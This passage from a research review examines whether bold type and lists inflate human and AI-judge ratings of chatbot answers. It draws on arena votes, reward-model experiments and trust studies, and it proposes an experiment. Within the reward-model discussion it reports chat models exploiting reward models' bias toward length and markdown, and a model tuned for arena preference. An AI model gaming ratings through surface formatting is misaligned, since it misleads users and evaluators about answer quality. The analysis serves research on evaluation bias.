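In conversations where the user had asked only one question before voting, bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in longer conversations. For evenly matched answers, these odds correspond to winning 56.5% and 51.8% of votes. These estimates come from a version of the analysis that limits the influence of extreme cases, so they are not directly comparable with the overall figure of 19.0%. Adding length and language to the analysis reduced the increases in odds to 15.8% and 3.1%.

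One explanation is that people rely less on surface cues once they have more evidence about each model. After several questions, a voter has seen whether each model follows instructions and how it responds to corrections. This fits research on persuasion, in which surface cues tend to matter less to people who are thinking about the arguments. But a vote after one question may also be careful, and users chose whether to continue. Those who continued may have had different kinds of questions, or may have found the first answers hard to tell apart and continued for that reason.

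The way the researchers counted formatting may also contribute to the drop. They added up the bold phrases in all of a model's answers before the vote, so a difference of 20 phrases could appear in a single answer or be spread over five, where it would be less noticeable. This can't easily explain the whole drop, though, because they counted list items the same way and the association for list items hardly changed (9.0% after one question and 7.8% after several).

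### Bias or quality

Two different preferences could produce the same votes for answers with more bold type. Voters may like bold type regardless of what it highlights, in which case a model can gain votes by adding it to poor answers, and style control makes the ranking fairer. Or voters may be responding only to the points in good answers, which may contain more bold type because they make several distinct points and mark each one. Style control would then penalise models for organising their answers well.

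Adjusting for model strength accounts for the possibility that stronger models use more bold type overall, but not for differences between answers by the same model. On questions it handles well, a model may write answers that are both more accurate and better organised. In the French votes, bold type was associated with 29.1% higher odds before the adjustment and 11.0% after it, so much of the raw association came from differences between models.

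Models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This fits the idea that better models format more, but the ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation would also appear if formatting had won votes for mediocre models. Bold type was associated with winning in eight of nine types of task, including advice and summaries. The exception was translation, where there is seldom any reason to use bold, so voters may like it only where it is useful. But there were only 2,451 votes on translations, too few to rule out a positive association, and the tasks were sorted by a keyword program whose accuracy nobody had checked.

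Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether style control made the ranking agree better with benchmarks, sets of test problems that measure what models can do. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
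| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Controlling for formatting slightly reduced agreement on these three benchmarks and on all four of the others tested. None of the seven reductions was statistically significant, and they are not independent, because the benchmarks rank many of the same models. The samples also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose positions had changed most noticeably on the live site. The comparison therefore does not support the claim that style control reveals which models are most capable, but it does not show that raw votes are a better guide either.

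Even a clear fall in agreement would not prove that formatting is a sign of a good answer. The companies with the most capable models might also train them hardest to please users, so their models would use more formatting even if it made no answer better. Controlling for formatting would then reduce agreement with benchmarks because formatting would help identify capable models, even though voters would be wrong to reward it. Benchmarks also test hard problems in science and mathematics, while many people use arenas for everyday questions, where the model that is best at mathematics may not give the most useful answer.

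Formatting may also make an answer easier to follow without making it more accurate. A traveller who needs a train time may reasonably prefer the version with the time in bold. Whether that preference should count depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings together, which at least shows how much a model's position depends on the adjustment. To find out whether formatting itself wins votes, researchers need experiments that change the formatting and keep the content fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their data were observational, and they planned to run randomised trials.

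### How preferences reach trained models

Votes affect both how developers build models and how the public ranks them. In April 2025, Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Chatbot Arena. The arena later said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". This version was one of the models that fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

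Developers commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. This training often uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores for answers in place of the strengths of AI models. The developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers earn higher scores. A slight preference for formatting can grow at this stage, because adding bold type is easier than improving the content.

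Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data a reward model needs to pick up such a preference. They removed every example containing bold type or lists from a set of training comparisons. Then they added a few pairs of answers identical except for format, always marking the formatted one as better. When pairs with bold type made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for the bold version of otherwise identical answers rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. The same proportion of pairs with lists raised its preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

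These added pairs were unusually easy to learn from because the formatted answer always won and the two answers differed in no other way. In real votes, bold type gives only a slight advantage and comes with many other differences. Zhang and colleagues also tested the reward model on pairs made in the same way as the added ones. The experiment shows that a small but consistent bias is enough to produce a strong preference, but it doesn't show that ordinary votes would produce one as strong.

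They then trained chat models with these reward models. The chat models used bold type and lists more often, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. The increase was larger when the chat model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a fixed set, probably because it could build on what had already scored well.

Deleting examples with formatting removed 57% of the comparisons from the original data and made the reward model less accurate on other tests. Zhang and colleagues had more success training the reward model to give separate scores for format and quality, and then using only the quality score. The model's preference for bold type fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on most of the tests.

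*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic case because its data include no added biased examples. The data contain over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people, including specialists in science and programming. On general questions, the preferred answers averaged 3.5 bold phrases and the rejected ones 2.3. The preferred answers were also 8.7% longer.

The team trained one reward model on the English-language comparisons and another on comparisons in other languages, and used each to train a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3. The table shows the average answer to the 80 questions of MT Bench, a test for chat models:

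| | Before training | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,828 | 6,920 | 1,830 |
| Headings | 0.7 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Bold phrases | 3.2 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| List items | 5.1 | 16.5 | 5.0 |

Training with the English reward model made answers nearly four times as long, although the answers in the comparisons it had learned from differed in length by only 9% to 19%. Wang and colleagues say the chat model exploited the reward model's preferences for length and markdown. But most of the extra bold type and list items came with the extra length. For the same amount of text, bold type increased by only about a quarter, list items became slightly rarer, and headings became about two and a half times as frequent.

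The multilingual results also suggest that length mattered more than bold type. In those comparisons, preferred answers had 76% more bold phrases than rejected ones, a larger gap than in the general English data, but the chat model trained on them did not use more bold. Preferred answers were only 3.6% longer, and the chat model's answers stayed the same length. Training a model on people's preference for formatted answers therefore does not necessarily make it use more formatting.

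Wang and colleagues note that the longer answers may be useful to some people. When they asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the chat model trained with the English reward model also explained the notation and gave tips on composing, which a beginner might appreciate. Its average score on MT Bench rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10, while the chat model trained with the multilingual reward model scored 8.81. But the scores came from another AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, which in tests by Zhang and colleagues chose the version with bold text over an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time. The higher score could therefore reflect better answers, GPT-4 Turbo's formatting bias, or both.

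## Formatting against accuracy when the content of AI answers is held fixed

Votes from live arenas can't show whether formatting makes people overrate AI answers, because answers with more bold type also differ in content. Formatting inflates a rating if it raises readers' ratings of an answer's quality or accuracy without making the answer more accurate or helping readers understand it better. Suppose readers rate the accuracy of a plain answer at 6 out of 10 and the same answer with bold type and bullet points at 7. If they do equally well on a test of what each version said, formatting has inflated the rating by one point.

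To measure how much formatting inflates perceived accuracy, researchers would have to vary formatting and correctness separately. No published experiment on AI answers appears to have done this. The closest studies either changed the formatting without adding errors or varied something else, such as length or tone.

### The same answer with and without markdown

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, mainly studied AI models that judge other models' answers, a cheap substitute for human raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general facts, once in markdown and once in plain prose. Five AI models then chose the better version of each answer or called a tie. Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of these content-matched pairs, with the formatting displayed and the order randomised:

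| Judge | Chose markdown | Chose plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (60 verdicts) | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Soumik concludes that four of the five AI judges were biased, because they preferred markdown much more often than people did. But with Soumik's 13-point margin of error, the 95% interval for how often people preferred markdown runs from about 44% to 70%, so the result doesn't show whether people in general prefer it.

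Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 60 verdicts as independent when two people judged the same 30 pairs. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. Soumik also knew what the study was about.

The two annotators chose the answer they would prefer to read and use, not the one they thought more accurate, so even a clear preference for markdown would not have shown that formatting inflates judgments of accuracy. The AI judges' preference for markdown may have been partly reasonable, since it was strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Soumik suggests that structure may help readers of technical answers.

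Soumik tested the AI judges in 2025, and newer models may behave differently. But if people's preference for markdown is as weak as these two annotators' verdicts suggest, developers who use these judges in place of people will overestimate it.

### How many votes a small preference needs

Suppose people choose the formatted version 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this preference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about 780 independent votes:

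n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The first term in the brackets allows for chance variation when there is no preference, the second allows for it when there is one, and 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. A study with 60 independent votes has only about a 12% chance of detecting a 55% preference, and can reliably detect only a preference of about 68% or more. Reliably detecting the preference for bold type in the French arena votes, about 52.6%, would take roughly 2,900 votes.

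Votes from the same person are usually not independent, because some people like lists and others don't. If each rater judges 20 pairs and any two of a rater's votes have a correlation of 0.05, the researcher needs 1,500 votes from about 76 people, roughly twice as many votes as if they were all independent.

Showing that people have no meaningful preference takes just as much data. A researcher might decide in advance that a preference is too small to matter if people choose one version between 45% and 55% of the time. Showing reliably that the rate falls within that range takes about 860 independent votes, even if people really choose each version half the time.

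Two studies detected no effect of presentation on credibility or trust, though both could have missed a small one. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found that people rated texts as similarly credible whichever user interface displayed them. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had 214 people rate unlabelled posts, some of which an AI model had revised, mostly by making them longer and adding paragraphs and punctuation. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ detectably between the revised posts and the originals.

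The study by Joos and colleagues also changed wording and layout together, so a gain from one could have cancelled a loss from the other. The average also hid differences between the instructions given to the models, with more detailed instructions producing posts that people trusted more. One of these instructions told the model to add an idea that was not in the original post, and people rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy even though the author had never checked the idea.

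### Factual errors and the choice of raters

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether raters penalise factual errors more than brevity or bad grammar. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. One answer with major errors, for example, advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day. They checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

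A crowd of 377 online workers made 5,280 comparisons between these answers. Twenty experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, made 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the choices into ratings on the chess-style scale that arenas use:

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
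| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

On these ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time with the crowd but only 31% of the time with the experts (counting a tie as half a win). Among correct answers, both groups favored length about equally, and the longer answer would win about 68% of the time with experts and 67% with the crowd. The groups differed much more over errors. Between two long answers, a correct one would beat one with major errors 83% of the time with experts, compared with 59% with the crowd.

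Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so their preference for the short correct answers over the long wrong ones could partly be chance. The 83% figure is less likely to be due to chance because the gap behind it is about twice as large. The experts were well-educated readers rather than specialists in the subjects, and the study doesn't show whether they knew more than the crowd or took more care.

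When Wu and Aji had the crowd judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, short correct answers and short answers with major errors still got nearly the same accuracy rating (963 and 955). Experts rated them 1040 and 787. A separate accuracy question therefore seems to help only if raters look for errors.

The ungrammatical answers come closest to testing ease of reading. The crowd rated them about the same as well-written answers with major errors, and may have done so because they mistook smooth prose for quality. But raters were judging the whole answer and could fairly mark it down for bad grammar. Length is not strictly a surface cue either, because a longer answer usually gives more advice.

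These results are now mainly of historical interest. The answers were much shorter than those chatbots usually give today, and many of the planted errors were blatant. The experiment showed that paid crowd workers in 2023 often failed to penalise such errors, but it did not measure how often present-day users miss a subtle error in a long, well-organised answer.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

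In another experiment from the same year, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), researchers told several language models to answer authoritatively, with caution and uncertainty, in simple language or in complex language. Crowd workers marked each answer for problems such as factual errors, and the researchers compared the errors they reported with those found in their own careful check of a sample of 300 answers.

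Crowd workers underreported factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

This is better evidence of misjudged accuracy than a preference vote, because it compares the crowd's judgments with a separate check. But the researchers did that check themselves while testing their own hypothesis, and the assertive and cautious answers were different texts. A model that writes more confidently may also make errors that are harder to find. Assertiveness also differs from ease of reading. Language complexity is closer to ease of reading, and it did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowd reported.

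Hosking and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. When they showed raters an answer the model had written to a different question, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also marked it as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge whether the claims were true regardless of the question. Their low opinion of the answer had apparently affected their judgment of its facts. A good opinion based on layout could plausibly raise ratings of factual accuracy in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

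Later studies of tone and length fit the same pattern. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less willing to accept its wrong answers. UC Irvine (2025) reports that longer explanations gave people more confidence in an AI model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. But neither study changed only the format, because a hedge gives readers some information about reliability and a longer explanation gives them more to read.

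### Fluent text that is false

Polished AI prose may leave readers unable to tell true claims from false ones. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Fluency Trap". In the study, 81 people rated short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, but matched the true ones in length and tone.

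Without any label, the false summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78 (p = 0.43). Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that readers relied on fluency when they had no other cue, and some participants said they had judged the text by how well it flowed. But every summary was fluent, so the experiment cannot show what fluency contributed. Readers who had never studied the history of silk might have been just as bad at telling true summaries from false ones if the prose had been clumsy.

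The result is also compatible with readers having a modest ability to recognise the truth, since the p-value implies a 95% interval of about −1.7 to 0.7 points for the true-minus-false difference. Truth was also confounded with topic, because in the unlabelled condition the true summary was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha. Readers who found quantum computing harder to believe in general would have lowered the average for true text.

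When a panel beside the text correctly showed how many of its claims had support, true summaries averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93, so people could use evidence when they had it. The researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always right, whereas a real checking system would sometimes be wrong.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people rated an AI system's genuine answers as more accurate than its hallucinations (invented answers), a difference far too large to be chance (F(1, 594) = 510.86). How well people recognise falsehoods presumably depends on what they know and how plausible the falsehoods are. An experiment on formatting therefore needs errors that only some readers will catch, because formatting can't make people worse at a task they already fail completely.

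### Greater leniency or poorer discrimination

Formatting could lead people to accept more wrong answers either by making them more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, or by making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two effects.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of correctness, and that the reader accepts the answer if this impression is strong enough. Correct answers tend to give stronger impressions than incorrect ones, but the two overlap. If H is the share of correct answers that people accept and F is the share of incorrect ones, then

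d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The first measure, d′, is how well people discriminate, and zero means that they can't tell right from wrong at all. The second, c, is their threshold for accepting an answer, and a lower value means greater leniency.

In an invented example, people accept 80% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones when the text is plain, and 85% and 60% when it has formatting:

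| Version | Accept correct | Accept incorrect | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Formatted | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |

Discrimination hardly changes, while the threshold falls considerably, so formatting mainly made people more lenient. If it had instead reduced d′ to 0.50 and left the threshold alone, people would have accepted about 75% of correct answers and 57% of incorrect ones. Acceptance of incorrect answers is similar in the two cases (60% and 57%), so a study that shows people only incorrect answers can't distinguish leniency from poorer discrimination.

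Whether leniency leads to more mistakes depends on how many of the answers are correct. If half are correct, people in this example judge 65% of plain answers correctly and 62.5% of formatted ones. If 90% are correct, the figures are 77% and 80.5%, because the additional correct answers people accept outnumber the additional wrong ones. Those wrong answers could still do more harm than the correct ones do good, for instance in medicine.

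When people compare two answers, leniency matters if only one is formatted. If people in the example choose whichever answer seems more likely to be correct, they will pick a correct answer over an incorrect one about 72% of the time when both are plain, and 66% of the time when only the incorrect answer is formatted.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, published results that allow the same calculation. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, together with answers from a fictional AI model. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and links to sources. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the overall percentages of people who agreed:

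| What came with the answer | Agreed when correct | Agreed when incorrect | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones (a negative d′). Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer often matched what people already believed. Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong, whereas sources helped them tell the two apart. Only about a quarter of people shown sources clicked on one, but some said they had changed their answer because a source contradicted the model.

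An explanation is content, so this doesn't show that layout makes people lenient. Kim and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's answers varied in length and in their use of lists, so they asked for a single paragraph to keep the form constant. This made sense for their purpose, but it removed the variation that a study of formatting would need.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use four answers to each question: plain and correct, formatted and correct, plain and incorrect, and formatted and incorrect. The incorrect versions would change one important claim and nothing else. The formatted versions would add bold type, line breaks and bullet points but no headings, since a heading adds words. Each rater would see only one answer to each question, which would make the purpose of the test harder to guess.

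Earlier studies offer workable measures. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked people to rate a chatbot response from completely inaccurate to completely accurate before telling them the correct answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Paying for correct judgments gives raters an incentive to look for errors. Most chatbot users have no such incentive, so the experiment should also include a group that isn't paid for accuracy.

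Raters should also mark any claim they think is false. With only an accept-or-reject question, someone who rejected an answer because they doubted a true claim would be scored as having detected the error. A short comprehension test would check whether formatting helped people understand the answer, and the time they need to find a particular fact would show whether it made the answer easier to use.

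The main possible results would have different meanings:

| Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Comprehension | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | Unchanged | Inflation through greater leniency |
| Fewer | More | Unchanged | Poorer discrimination |
| More | Fewer | Better | Formatting helps people judge the answer |
| Unchanged | Fewer | Unchanged | Formatting makes errors more visible |

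The last result is plausible because clear type seems to have made spelling mistakes easier to notice in school essays. It may also depend on where the error is, since bolding a false number could draw attention to the mistake and bolding other text could draw attention away from it. The experiment should therefore put the false claim in bold in some answers and in ordinary type in others.

If the invented percentages were true, an experiment would need about 300 independent judgments of each of the four kinds of answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in leniency, and about 17,000 of each to have the same chance of detecting the small drop in discrimination. An affordable experiment could therefore show whether formatting makes people noticeably more lenient, but it could not rule out a slight loss in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.
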